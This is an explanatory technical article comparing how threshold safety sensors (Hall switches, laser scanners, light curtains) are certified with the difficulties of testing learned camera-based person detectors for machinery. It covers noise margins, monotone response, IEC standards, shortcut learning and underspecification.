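# Why learned person detectors resist the testing used for threshold sensors

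## What a threshold sensor and a person detector each compute

A safety sensor makes a machine stop, slow down or stay still when someone could get hurt. Most older sensors respond to a single physical quantity, such as a magnetic field, a pressure or the light falling on a photocell. A newer kind uses a camera and software that has learned from examples to recognise people. Each sensor helps carry out a job that engineers call a safety function. The safety function considered here is to stop the machine if a person is in the danger zone.

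A threshold sensor measures one physical quantity and switches its output when the value crosses a set limit. For example, a sensor under a driverless warehouse truck can cut the drive when the truck reaches a magnetic strip in the floor marking the edge of an area where people work on foot. The sensor doesn't detect people; whoever laid the strip decided in advance where they would be. A person detector is a function, trained on labelled examples, that takes an image and reports whether and where a person is present. With a camera on the same truck, its output can also be reduced to a yes or no that cuts the drive.

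The camera can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to report a person who is present, which is dangerous because the truck keeps moving. A false trip is a report of a person who is not there. On a factory floor, a false trip usually interrupts production without endangering anyone, but this depends on the machine. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a car that brakes on a highway because its system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead.

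A camera takes many images a second, so it captures a long run of them as one person walks up to the truck. An encounter is the whole event in which a person comes within the zone the detector must protect. Missing the person in one image may do no harm, but missing them in every image that arrives early enough for braking does. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses an aircraft system built on this distinction. The system's network looks for No Entry signs beside taxiways and gives a separate result for each image. A later stage confirms a sign only if enough images in a run of 12 contain a detection, whether or not those images are consecutive.

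### From field strength to a switched output

Many magnetic detectors rely on the Hall effect, in which a magnetic field passing through a thin, current-carrying plate produces a small voltage across it. In Micronas' *HallSwitch HAL5xx* family of chips, this voltage is proportional to the field. A comparator circuit compares the voltage with a threshold, and the output switches when the field exceeds the limit.

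There are in fact two limits. In Texas Instruments' *Digital Hall Sensor Functionality*, the output switches on when the field $B$ rises above the operate point $B_{OP}$ and stays on until the field falls below a lower value, the release point $B_{RP}$. Written out, with $s_t$ for the output at time $t$ (1 for on, 0 for off):

$$s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } B_t > B_{OP} \\ 0 & \text{if } B_t < B_{RP} \\ s_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

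The gap between the limits is called hysteresis. Allegro MicroSystems' *Unipolar Hall-Effect Sensor IC Basics* explains that designers include it to filter out small fluctuations. Without it, if a truck parked with its sensor right at the edge of the strip, the sensor would keep switching on and off.

Actual parts vary, and the manufacturer states by how much. For one version of a Hall chip, Texas Instruments' *TMAG5115* (2022) gives an operate point that is typically 1 millitesla and stays between 0.2 and 1.7 millitesla over the rated temperature range. These figures cover nearly everything a user needs to know about when the chip will switch on. Because it is a latch, it switches off only in a field of opposite polarity.

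### From pixels to a reported box

A digital image is a grid of numbers. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) describes a small system, built as a student project at Chalmers University of Technology, that uses images of 160 by 160 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so each image consists of 76,800 numbers. The system recognises authorised individuals at a gate, so it classifies images and does not locate people in them, but its early stages are of the same kind as those in a detector that does.

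The numbers pass through layers. In a convolutional layer, the software slides a small window across the grid, three pixels by three in the Chalmers network. At each position it multiplies the values under the window by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products. A window with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives a large sum at some vertical edges and roughly zero on a blank wall. The Chalmers network produces 32 maps of such sums in its first block, 64 in the second and 128 in the third, and each block takes the previous block's output as its input. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson describe a progression from edges and simple textures to facial contours and then to more abstract features.

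Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training begins with more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them, over many passes through the labelled images, in whatever direction reduces the errors. The last layer then turns its raw results $z_i$, one for each possible label, into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The usual formula is called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The Chalmers gate opens only for a score of at least 0.95.

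A detector must also locate the person, so it produces many candidate boxes for each image, often several around the same body, each with its own score. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between the systems that train networks and those that run them, describes the usual clean-up. The software rounds the box corners to whole pixels, sorts the boxes by score, and applies non-maximum suppression, which discards a box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. The system reports each remaining box above a score limit as a person, and the machine stops if one of these boxes lies in the danger zone.

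The person detector also contains a threshold, which is the minimum score a box needs to be reported as a person. Lowering it can turn a miss into a detection, never the reverse, but it also causes more false trips. The threshold controls only this last step, after the boxes have been scored. If a person's box scores 0.02, the detector will not report that person at any threshold high enough to keep false trips tolerable in a factory.

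### Is the trouble randomness?

A common explanation for why these detectors are hard to approve is that they behave randomly. *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a white paper from the industrial automation maker Omron, contrasts a "deterministic linear method", which always gives the same result, with a "stochastic non-linear method", which may give different results for the same inputs. Omron argues that if two redundant AI channels receive the same input but give different outputs, an engineer cannot tell a failed channel from a healthy one, so the system cannot be used in the safety-related part of a control system. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson also write that identical inputs may lead to different outputs, particularly when the data or the model's internal state varies.

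A trained network with fixed weights is mostly deterministic. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) defines a process as non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and as stochastic if probability theory can also describe the outcomes. In its example of non-determinism, the PyTorch library chooses how to execute training code while the code is running, so two training runs on the same images can produce different networks. But the manufacturer ships only one of those networks, and its weights no longer change. Pai concludes that an identical input to such a network always produces the same response, whether right or wrong.

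Part of the confusion probably comes from the score, which looks like a probability and loosely is one, although computing it involves no randomness. An insurer's life table also gives a probability for every age, and that probability is the same each time somebody looks it up.

A detector that keeps learning in service changes its weights, so the same image may produce a different output from one day to the next. Hardware and supporting software can also affect the output, because computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reports tests of a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards with three different processor designs. All 1,000 outputs matched to the last bit across the boards. On one board,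 switching only the software routines that do the arithmetic changed all 1,000 outputs slightly but none of the predicted labels. Those differences disappeared when the network was converted to 8-bit whole numbers.

That example was a classifier, and a detector has more steps where a tiny difference can grow. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) reports detection results that differed between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, apparently because the two broke ties between boxes differently before the overlap filtering. Sorting the boxes by a fixed rule restored agreement. *SysNoise* found that hardware vendors' ready-made versions of these last steps often don't match one another. These differences don't show that a detector behaves randomly, but they are good reasons to treat the weights, the software that runs them and the chip as one item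 under test, and to suspect any result obtained on a different combination.

Camera noise can also change a network's output. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed a water bottle twice with a phone that nobody touched between the shots. The same network labelled one photograph "water bottle" and the other "bubble". The photographs looked identical, but sensor noise had altered some pixels, so the variation was in the network's input. When the researchers ran the same stored images on five phones, they found no evidence that the processors were a significant source of disagreement. The network is an old image classifier, so the example is little guide to how often a current person detector's output would flip.

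Read strictly, "same input, same output" describes the Hall switch less well than the person detector. Between the switch's release and operate points, the same field can produce either output, depending on what came before, but people accept this because the rule is known.

The property people find lacking in the person detector is better called predictability than determinism. A device is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. It is predictable if someone who knows its output for some inputs can work out its output for others without trying them. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, republished unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), makes much the same distinction. It describes the models as often deterministic, although their output seems probabilistic because nobody can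 be sure how they will respond to every state of a complex environment.

Where, then, does a failure probability come from, if the function is fixed? Pai's answer is that it comes from the inputs. Let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equal 1 if the network $f$ responds wrongly to input $x$ and 0 if it responds correctly, and let $\Pr(x)$ be the chance that $x$ occurs in use. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

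Suppose a detector always misses people who crouch behind a pallet and finds everybody else. At a site where one encounter in 10,000 is of that kind, its miss rate is 0.0001. At a site where fitters kneel behind pallets to work in one encounter out of 50, its miss rate is 0.02, which is 200 times higher, even though its weights are the same. This supports Omron's second argument in its white paper, that the error probability of an AI system shifts over time because the data in operation may not resemble the training data, whereas functional safety assumes a constant failure rate. That argument holds even if the network has no randomness.

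### One measurable quantity, or none

Both devices are non-linear, so the term does not distinguish them. A linear function doubles its output when its input doubles. A Hall switch that is off at 0.8 millitesla and on at 1.6 has a step output instead, which is highly non-linear. Engineers who call a person detector non-linear usually mean, more loosely, that its output does not follow any measurable input quantity in a simple, known way.

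The Hall switch has a monotone response, meaning that more of the measured quantity never makes detection less likely. The person detector lacks this property. Texas Instruments notes in its account of position sensors that as the magnet approaches, the field at the sensor grows stronger and the switch turns on. If a working switch has turned on at 1.7 millitesla, it will also be on at 2 and at 5, other conditions being equal, so nobody needs to test each value in between.

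A Hall switch can be tested along a single axis, magnetic field strength, but a person detector has no such axis. Size in the image is probably the best candidate, since larger figures are generally easier to detect, but this doesn't hold for every image. Someone who steps very close to the camera appears larger, but their head and feet may fall outside the frame. More light helps only until it washes out the picture. A technician who doubts a Hall switch can check it with a calibrated field meter, but no instrument measures how much of a person is present.

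In a person detector, the training set takes the place of the missing quantity. ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes functions based on a known scientific relationship between their key parameters from functions for which no scientific model exists. For the second kind, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the selection of training data replaces a formal specification of behaviour. The detector's criterion for "person" is whatever its weights encode after training on a particular set of labelled pictures.

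Using a camera or complex software does not by itself create this difficulty. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), writing from two German occupational safety bodies, describe a conventional system that merges the images of three optical sensors into a three-dimensional picture of a danger zone and stops the machine when any object enters. They count it among the systems that established methods can assess, even though its software is complex. The system only has to establish that something occupies a space, which is a matter of geometry. It therefore also stops the machine for every stray pallet, and avoiding those stops is one reason for wanting a detector that can tell a pallet from a person.

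### A broken part and a performance insufficiency

A Hall plate can crack, a camera cable can come loose, and a memory cell can flip a bit in one of the weights. In each case a part no longer works as it did when it left the factory, and replacing it fixes the problem. A person detector can also miss someone when every part is working correctly. ISO calls the underlying limit a performance insufficiency, meaning a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when activated by a specific condition, called the triggering condition. The kneeling fitter is a triggering condition. Replacing the unit with another of the same model doesn't help, because the new unit has the same weights.

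The term comes from a standard for road vehicles, but the distinction applies readily to machines. It fits awkwardly with the traditional practice in safety engineering, which allows for random faults only in hardware and attributes every software failure to a systematic fault. Mattiuzzo and colleagues consider that division untenable for most machine learning, and give the example of a system that keeps learning in operation. For a frozen network, the division seems to hold in part. The failure is systematic because the same image always produces it, but its frequency has to be treated statistically. ISO concedes that such insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures.

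A threshold sensor also has performance insufficiencies. If the installer buries the strip too deep, the field at the truck may never reach the operate point, and the switch will stay off, as designed. An engineer can look up that limit in millitesla on the data sheet and order a stronger strip. A person detector's data sheet can't give a corresponding limit, because nobody, including its developers, has a list of the people it will fail to recognise.

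## How a threshold sensor is shown to be good enough

Approval of a threshold sensor starts with its data sheet, where the manufacturer states what the sensor will detect and in which conditions. A test laboratory then tries the sensor in the hardest of those conditions, often with a standard object, called a test piece, in place of a person. Engineers also break parts of the sensor on purpose to see whether the machine still stops, and they calculate how often parts will fail in service. A modest number of measurements is enough because engineers can use a physical model of the sensor to predict how it will behave in conditions they haven't tested.

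### The claim and the test piece

Engineers call the manufacturer's claim the detection capability. *Safety of machinery* (2025), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety laser scanners (IEC 61496-3), defines it as the ability to detect specified test pieces in a specified zone. A laser scanner sends pulses of infrared light and calculates the distance to an object from the time the reflection takes to return. For a scanner that sweeps a single plane, the test piece is a cylinder, and the supplier states a diameter between 30 and 200 millimetres.

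*Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes trials at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that used an upright cylinder 70 millimetres across and 400 tall. Researchers pushed it on a small cart into the path of a moving driverless truck. The cylinder can stand in for a pedestrian, despite looking little like one, because a scanner responds only to where an object is, how wide it is and how much infrared light it reflects. A leg in pale trousers is wider and brighter than a thin, dark cylinder, so a scanner that detects the cylinder will detect the leg too. The scanner's response is monotone, like the Hall switch's, but in two quantities, width and reflectance, instead of one.

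The cylinder has to be dark enough to represent the darkest clothing the scanner is meant to detect, and IEC derives the minimum reflectivity from what people wear. In one design that IEC describes, neighbouring beams are never further apart than half the cylinder's diameter, even at the greatest distance, so at least one whole beam always lands on the cylinder. For a 70-millimetre cylinder 4 metres away, that means a gap of at most 35 millimetres, or about half a degree between beams. Once an engineer has checked this angle, there is no need to test the cylinder in many positions to see whether it can slip between two beams.

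### The worst corner

The magnetic sensor under the warehouse truck measures a field that gets weaker if the installer lays the strip deeper, if the magnet is hot, or if the magnet has lost strength with age. The field needed to switch the sensor may also shift with temperature and supply voltage. If distance, temperature, voltage and age each have two permitted extremes, there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations of extremes, which engineers call corners.

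An engineer who knows whether each quantity raises or lowers the sensor's response can test only the worst corner. If any of those directions is unknown, the engineer can test all 16 corners. Either way, the result covers every milder combination, provided that the response is monotone in each quantity. This needs checking because a chip's switching limit might, for example, be highest at a moderate temperature, and tests at the two extremes would then miss the worst case. The laboratory would have to step through the temperature range instead, which is tedious but manageable for a single quantity.

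The worst case also has to include variation between units. A designer using the Texas Instruments chip has to plan for the highest permitted operate point, 1.7 millitesla, not the typical one. For laser scanners, IEC lists many influences that suppliers must take into account, including component tolerances, automatic gain control, pixels that are too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and the number of objects in the zone. Suppliers must also consider the worst-case signal-to-noise ratio and the standard deviation of the measurements.

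### A margin of five standard deviations

Suppose a sensor switches when its reading exceeds 0.50 units, and this is the highest limit of any unit sold. In the worst permitted corner the field is 0.75. Individual readings scatter around that value because of electrical noise, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05. The margin, counted in standard deviations, is

$$k = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{0.05} = 5$$

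The sensor misses when noise drags a reading below 0.50. If the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the usual bell curve, the probability of this is

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its centre. That comes to about 2.9 missed readings in 10 million.

The sensor misses fewer readings in milder conditions. At a field of 1.00, the margin is ten standard deviations and the probability of a miss drops below $10^{-23}$. So the probability of a miss at the worst corner is an upper bound for every permitted condition, as long as the noise is no greater anywhere else.

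An engineer can get this figure without taking 10 million readings. They might take 100 in the worst corner, and the lowest would probably be around 0.62, well above the limit. They would then use the bell curve to extrapolate below that reading. Without assuming a noise model, they would need millions of trials to support the same claim.

The noise model does most of the work here. If the engineer knows only the mean and the standard deviation, and nothing about the shape of the noise, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives the best available guarantee:

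$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2} = \frac{1}{26}$$

Assuming a bell curve improves on this by a factor of more than 100,000. The assumption has a decent physical basis, since electrical noise is mostly the sum of many small, independent disturbances, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. But 100 readings can't confirm the assumption for events this rare.

The result is also sensitive to the estimate of $\sigma$. If the true value is 0.055 instead of 0.05, the margin shrinks to about 4.5 standard deviations and the miss probability rises to 2.7 in a million, nearly ten times higher. An error of that size is quite possible with 100 readings, so a careful engineer would use an upper confidence limit for $\sigma$. If 100 readings give an estimate of 0.05, the 95% upper limit is about 0.057, which gives roughly 5 misses in a million. With 1,000 readings, the limit falls to about 0.052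 and the miss probability to 7 in 10 million. Many sensors deliver 1,000 readings in seconds, so this improvement takes little time.

### Broken parts

The calculation so far applies to a working sensor. To find out what happens when a part fails, engineers use fault injection, which means introducing faults one at a time, for example by cutting a wire or shorting an output, and checking that the machine still reaches a safe state. In a simple version of the magnetic sensor, the controller gets the same signal from a cut wire as from a floor without a strip, so the truck would drive on into the area where people work. A single test is enough to find this fault, and one remedy is to fit two chips with opposite outputs, because a cut wire then produces a combination that can't occur in normal use.

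The IEC standard for laser scanners lists single faults and includes tests of how the scanner performs under fault conditions. A fault counts even if the scanner still detects objects but needs them to be larger or brighter than before. In a Type 2 device, the lower of the standard's two grades, such a fault must lead to lock-out by the next periodic self-test, or within one minute if the tests run more than once a minute. In lock-out, the device holds the machine stopped until someone deals with the fault.

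IEC describes a self-test for Type 3, the higher grade. On each sweep, a scanner with a rotating mirror also measures a reference object outside the protected zone. If the reflection from that object weakens, the scanner has lost sensitivity. The test works because the designer knows in advance what a working scanner should measure there.

Engineers then estimate how often a fault will slip past the self-tests. The figure for this is PFHd, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For a sensor with a single channel, and self-tests that run often enough to catch a fault before anyone needs the sensor, a good approximation is

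$$\text{PFH}_d \approx \lambda_D\,(1 - DC)$$

Here $\lambda_D$ is the total rate of dangerous component failures, and $DC$ is the diagnostic coverage, the share of those failures that the self-tests catch. If the components together fail dangerously twice in a million hours and the self-tests catch 90% of those failures, PFHd is $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions in performance levels from a to e, and this value falls in the band for level d. To reach that level, the safety function must also meet the standard's conditions on how the circuit is built.

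This calculation also uses a model in place of trials. The failure rates come from component manufacturers and from records of parts in service, and the engineer assumes they stay constant over the product's life. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, one sensor would run an average of about 570 years before a dangerous undetected failure, so testing finished sensors until they failed would be impractical.

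PFHd covers only broken parts. The 2.9 missed readings in 10 million come from a working sensor, so the calculation above doesn't include them. The sensor's detection probability needs separate evidence, though a buyer might mistake "performance level d" on a label for the overall chance of missing a person.

### Light curtains, laser scanners and cameras

The IEC 61496 family of standards applies this procedure to light-based devices for protecting people. One such device, the light curtain, is a row of beams between an emitter and a receiver, and it stops the machine when something blocks a beam. The edition for light curtains (IEC, 2020) includes tests under misalignment, extraneous light and environmental stress. Extraneous light matters because a lamp shining into the receiver might keep it from registering that someone's arm has blocked a beam.

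Noise in a laser scanner's distance measurements can make a test piece just inside the edge of the protected zone appear to be just outside it. IEC therefore requires the supplier to specify a tolerance zone, an extra strip beyond the edge, wide enough for the scanner to detect the test piece everywhere inside the protected zone with at least a minimum probability. If the distance readings had a standard deviation of 20 millimetres, a margin of five standard deviations would need a strip 100 millimetres wide, before any allowance for systematic errors. The minimum probability differs between Type 2 and Type 3, and the 2025 edition changed it for Type 2, so a certificate issued under the 2018 edition may be based on a different figure.

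A scanner may also require several detections before it switches, so that a speck of dust doesn't stop the machine. This makes the requirement on each measurement stricter. If the scanner must detect a person in all $M$ measurements, and the errors are independent, the probability of a miss in each measurement can be only about $1/M$ of the overall probability of a miss. To keep the overall probability at 2.9 in 10 million with $M = 10$, each measurement needs a margin of about 5.4 standard deviations instead of 5. IEC plots this relationship for Gaussian noise and values of $M$ up to 50.

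Cameras can qualify too. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), specification 61496-4-2, covers a camera that watches a fixed reference pattern and detects an object when the object hides part of the pattern. The device needs no information about the object's thickness, shape or surface, so a test piece can stand in for a person. Both this specification and the laser scanner standard exclude complex classification, so they don't cover a detector that must distinguish a person from a pallet.

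### Sensors without a standard of their own

The first part of IEC 62998, published as IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), applies to sensors that protect people when product standards such as IEC 61496 don't exist for them or leave gaps. It allows for outdoor use and includes sensors that classify a body or distinguish it from other objects.

The specification grades sensors by performance class. A presentation from the sensor maker SICK, *Autonomous Mobile Robots Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D LiDAR* (Nehrkorn and Glieden, 2019), matches classes A to F to performance levels and to safety integrity levels (SIL), the grades used in the general standard IEC 61508. The table adds the PFHd bands of ISO 13849 and the corresponding types of laser scanner.

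| Performance level | PFHd per hour | SIL | IEC 62998 class | Laser scanner type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | – | A | – |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | – | B | – |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | C | 2 |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 2 | D | 3 |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3 | E | – |

Class F corresponds to SIL 4, for which there is no performance level. The last column links the classes to the types in IEC 61496. The scope of the 2019 specification, as reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, rules out any such link, partly to prevent misuse. However, the 2025 laser scanner standard matches class C to Type 2 and class D to Type 3 for suppliers who apply both documents. This fits what manufacturers already do. Hokuyo's *The standards for safety LiDAR*, for example, lists performance level d, SIL 2 and Type 3 together as the requirements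 for a safety laser scanner.

IEC 62998 also sets a coverage probability, which is the probability that the true value lies within the stated uncertainty of the measured one. In Nehrkorn and Glieden's example, a class B sensor that has to act once an hour needs a coverage probability above $1 - 10^{-5}$, with an uncertainty of 40 millimetres. So if the sensor places a person 2 metres away, the person should be more than 40 millimetres from that spot in fewer than one case in 100,000. At one demand an hour, that allows at most $10^{-5}$ errors per hour, which is the upper end of the PFHd band for level b. The scheme's designers apparently wanted a sensor without faults to err no more often than faults are allowed to cause dangerous failures. The presentation partly follows draft wording, however, so anyone assessing a sensor should take the required value from the published specification.

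IEC is drafting a full International Standard to replace the 2019 technical specification. The draft, whose Slovenian-titled edition is *Varnost strojev* (2026), was open for voting from 6 February to 1 May 2026. It would add requirements on radiation hazards and security vulnerabilities and expand the rules for using models. It also has a table of minimum values for coverage probability and "decision probability"; the latter presumably applies to sensors that report a decision instead of a measurement. The draft is marked as not for reference, and the catalogue entry for the European version lists a publication date of September 2027. Assessors should use the 2019 edition until the new one appears.

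The conventional procedure can also be applied to ultrasonic sensors. Begg (2026), in *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, reported on 30 June 2026 that a sensor from Sonair had become the first of its kind to gain certification. An ultrasonic sensor sends out sound and listens for echoes. People, pallets and parked trolleys all return echoes, so the sensor can trigger a stop without recognising any of them. The relevant physical property is how well an object reflects ultrasound, which is covered in an annex to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the third part of IEC 62998. A laboratory can therefore choose a test piece that reflects sound as weakly as the hardest person to detect. A buyer still has questions to ask about the certificate, above all which performance level it covers and which test piece the sensor had to find.

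### Where the method can go wrong

A surface may reflect light in a way that the test piece doesn't represent. IEC warns that a laser scanner can't detect a mirror-like object if it scatters less light back than the "black" test piece, and may also miss objects darker than the clothing considered in the standard. Shiny surfaces can also cause false detections. When Bostelman and colleagues placed a shiny flat plate in front of their truck, the scanner produced false readings much closer than the plate, and the truck repeatedly stopped and started. The industry attributed this to strong reflections blinding the scanner, and said the standards require it to shut down when that happens. Stopping is the safe error, but a truck that keeps stopping for no visible reason gives its operators a motive to switch the protection off.

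Interference from outside the device is harder to bound. The IEC tests for laser scanners include incandescent lamps, light reflected from the background, and two three-dimensional scanners of the same design pointed at each other or mounted side by side. These tests cover the sources of interference that the committee thought of for indoor use. Outdoors, some conditions have no agreed scale, so an engineer can't identify the worst combination of conditions to test. Nehrkorn and Glieden's presentation gives example limits for temperature (−40 to +40 °C) and rain (6 millimetres a minute), but for snow, fog and icing it only calls for field tests.

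Good detection also doesn't guarantee that the machine stops in time. In one set of the trials by Bostelman and colleagues, the test piece entered the truck's path inside the zone in which the scanner triggers an emergency stop. The truck always coasted past the line of the test piece before stopping, so it would have hit a person standing there. The detection zone has to be long enough for the braking distance, and even then it can't protect someone who steps out at the last moment.

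The noise model may also be wrong. Suppose a welding machine disturbs the sensor in the worked example during one reading in 10,000, raising the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.25 for those readings. The margin is then only one standard deviation, and the sensor gives a miss on about 16% of the disturbed readings. Averaged over all readings, the miss probability is about $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$, some 55 times the Gaussian figure. An engineer who took 100 readings would have a 99% chance of seeing no disturbance, and the data would look Gaussian. Taking more readings of the same kind helps only slowly. It is far more effective to find out what else runs in the building and to record the sensor's output while the welder is on.

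## Why a passed test says little about similar inputs

One test of a threshold sensor covers all milder conditions because the sensor's response is monotone. A person detector lacks this property, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows how that can happen.

### A detector with one input

Suppose a detector receives a single number $x$, the brightness of the scene, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A person is always present, so every time the detector reports nobody, it has made a miss. Neural networks consist largely of weighted sums and a very simple function, often the one called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. This detector uses it three times:

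$$\text{score}(x) = 4\,\text{relu}(x-0.1) - 10\,\text{relu}(x-0.4) + 12\,\text{relu}(x-0.6)$$

The detector reports a person when its score reaches 0.3. A tester tries brightness levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 and gets scores of 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4, so the detector passes all four tests. But it misses the person at every brightness between 0.55 and 0.65.

The first term starts at a brightness of 0.1 and adds 4 per unit of brightness, so the score reaches 1.2 at 0.4. Above 0.4, the second term subtracts 10 per unit while the first still adds 4, so the score falls to 0 at 0.6. The third term then raises it again. The detector also misses people below 0.175, but this is expected because the scene is nearly dark.

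For a monotone sensor, the pass at 0.2 would have guaranteed a pass in every brighter case. The weight of −10 removes that guarantee. If all three weights were positive, the score could never fall as $x$ rises. Designers can't ban negative weights, because networks need them. The edge-finding window described earlier, for example, subtracts one side of an image patch from the other.

When brightness is the only input, the tester can easily find the gap at 0.6 by sweeping the brightness in steps of 0.05. Random testing also works, given enough tries. Four random settings between 0.2 and 1 would all miss the gap 59% of the time, but 20 would all miss it only about 7% of the time.

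### From one number to three million

A one-megapixel colour image consists of 3 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images is therefore

$$256^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{7{,}200{,}000}$$

A camera that takes 30 images a second records fewer than a billion ($10^9$) in a year. Testing only the corners doesn't help either, because four quantities gave 16 corners but 3 million give $2^{3{,}000{,}000}$. Without a monotone response, the worst image also may not be at a corner.

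The raw count of possible images exaggerates the difficulty, because almost all of them look like television static and no camera will ever take them. The tester cares only about the far smaller set that shows people in the danger zone. But nobody knows exactly which images belong to that set. If someone could define it with a formula, they would use the formula as the detector instead of training one. The set is also very large. Fifteen factors such as posture, clothing, distance and lighting, with four settings each, give more than a billion combinations, which is why testers use grids that cover only a selection of them.

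The tester in the toy example knew to sweep brightness. In a real image, the equivalent of 0.6 could be some combination of a coat, a shadow and a stack of crates, and nobody knows in advance which combination.

### Rules that work by coincidence

Training rewards a network for getting the labelled examples right, whatever rule it uses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In one example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their location instead of their appearance, so it did well on new images of the same kind but no better than guessing once the shapes were moved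 around.

A third rule, counting white pixels, would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A test set drawn at random from the same collection can't distinguish the three rules, since all three give the right answers on it. The same problem occurs with real images. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, and another that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan.

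If everyone in a warehouse's training pictures wears an orange vest and walks along an aisle marked with a yellow line, a detector that learns to find orange patches beside yellow lines would score about as well as one that learns to find people. Held-out pictures from the same warehouse contain the same coincidence, so the first detector could pass thousands of tests on them and still miss a visiting electrician in grey overalls.

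Recent detectors still depend heavily on backgrounds. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors, including the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR, by placing unchanged objects on new natural backgrounds. Misses rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. Average precision (AP), the usual summary score for detectors, combines objects found with false reports over all thresholds. For YOLO26, misses rose by 159% while AP stayed at about 93% of its original level, so a buyer who looked only at AP would hardly notice the increase.

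Zlotnikov and colleagues ran this test on categories such as vehicles, animals and furniture, so the figures aren't miss rates for people. Cutting and pasting can also leave traces that cause a network to make errors, but the researchers found the same pattern in unaltered photographs. The detectors mostly failed to produce a candidate box for the objects they missed, so lowering the score threshold would recover few of them. Performance was best on backgrounds that were moderately typical for the object, and worse on both unusual and highly typical ones, so a tester can't rank scenes by how ordinary they are and test only one end of the scale.

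Training on images with altered backgrounds recovered some of the loss. Larger models still have this problem, though. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and found that even the best often relied on coincidental cues. Extra training on synthetic examples helped them handle unfamiliar coincidental cues but somewhat reduced their overall performance.

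### Equal scores, different detectors

The star-and-moon problem has several solutions that score equally well on the test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many such solutions. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting values. On ordinary test photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary scores did not usefully predict which networks would be more accurate on the pixelated photographs.

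Even on the ordinary photographs, any two of the networks gave different answers on about 16% of the images. Their scores don't reflect this disagreement because the networks made about the same number of errors, even though the errors differed.

Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is closer to what happens when a manufacturer changes camera supplier. They compared ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting point of their final training. The networks' performance varied little on images from the camera types used in training, but varied more on images from a new camera type.

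Newer detectors show a similar contrast, though the measurements come from different networks and datasets. *Order Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.15 AP points for detectors trained three times and tested on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes* (2026), a detector retrained in the same way varied by up to 2.8 points on unfamiliar objects. Averaging the weights over the course of training reduced that variation to 0.9 points.

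The best evidence here on detecting people is a small experiment in *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which trained the detector YOLOv11 three times on drone images of actors playing lost or injured people. In clear images, the three versions found 87% to 89% of the people. With a third of the light, they found 18% to 23%. The error ranges of the best and worst versions overlap slightly, so some of that spread may be chance.

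Underspecification limits how long a test result stays valid. The stated range for a Hall switch's operate point covers every chip of that design, but a retrained detector is closer to a new design. If developers retrain a detector to stop missing people behind pallets, it may start to miss some people it used to find, and its overall score may not show this.

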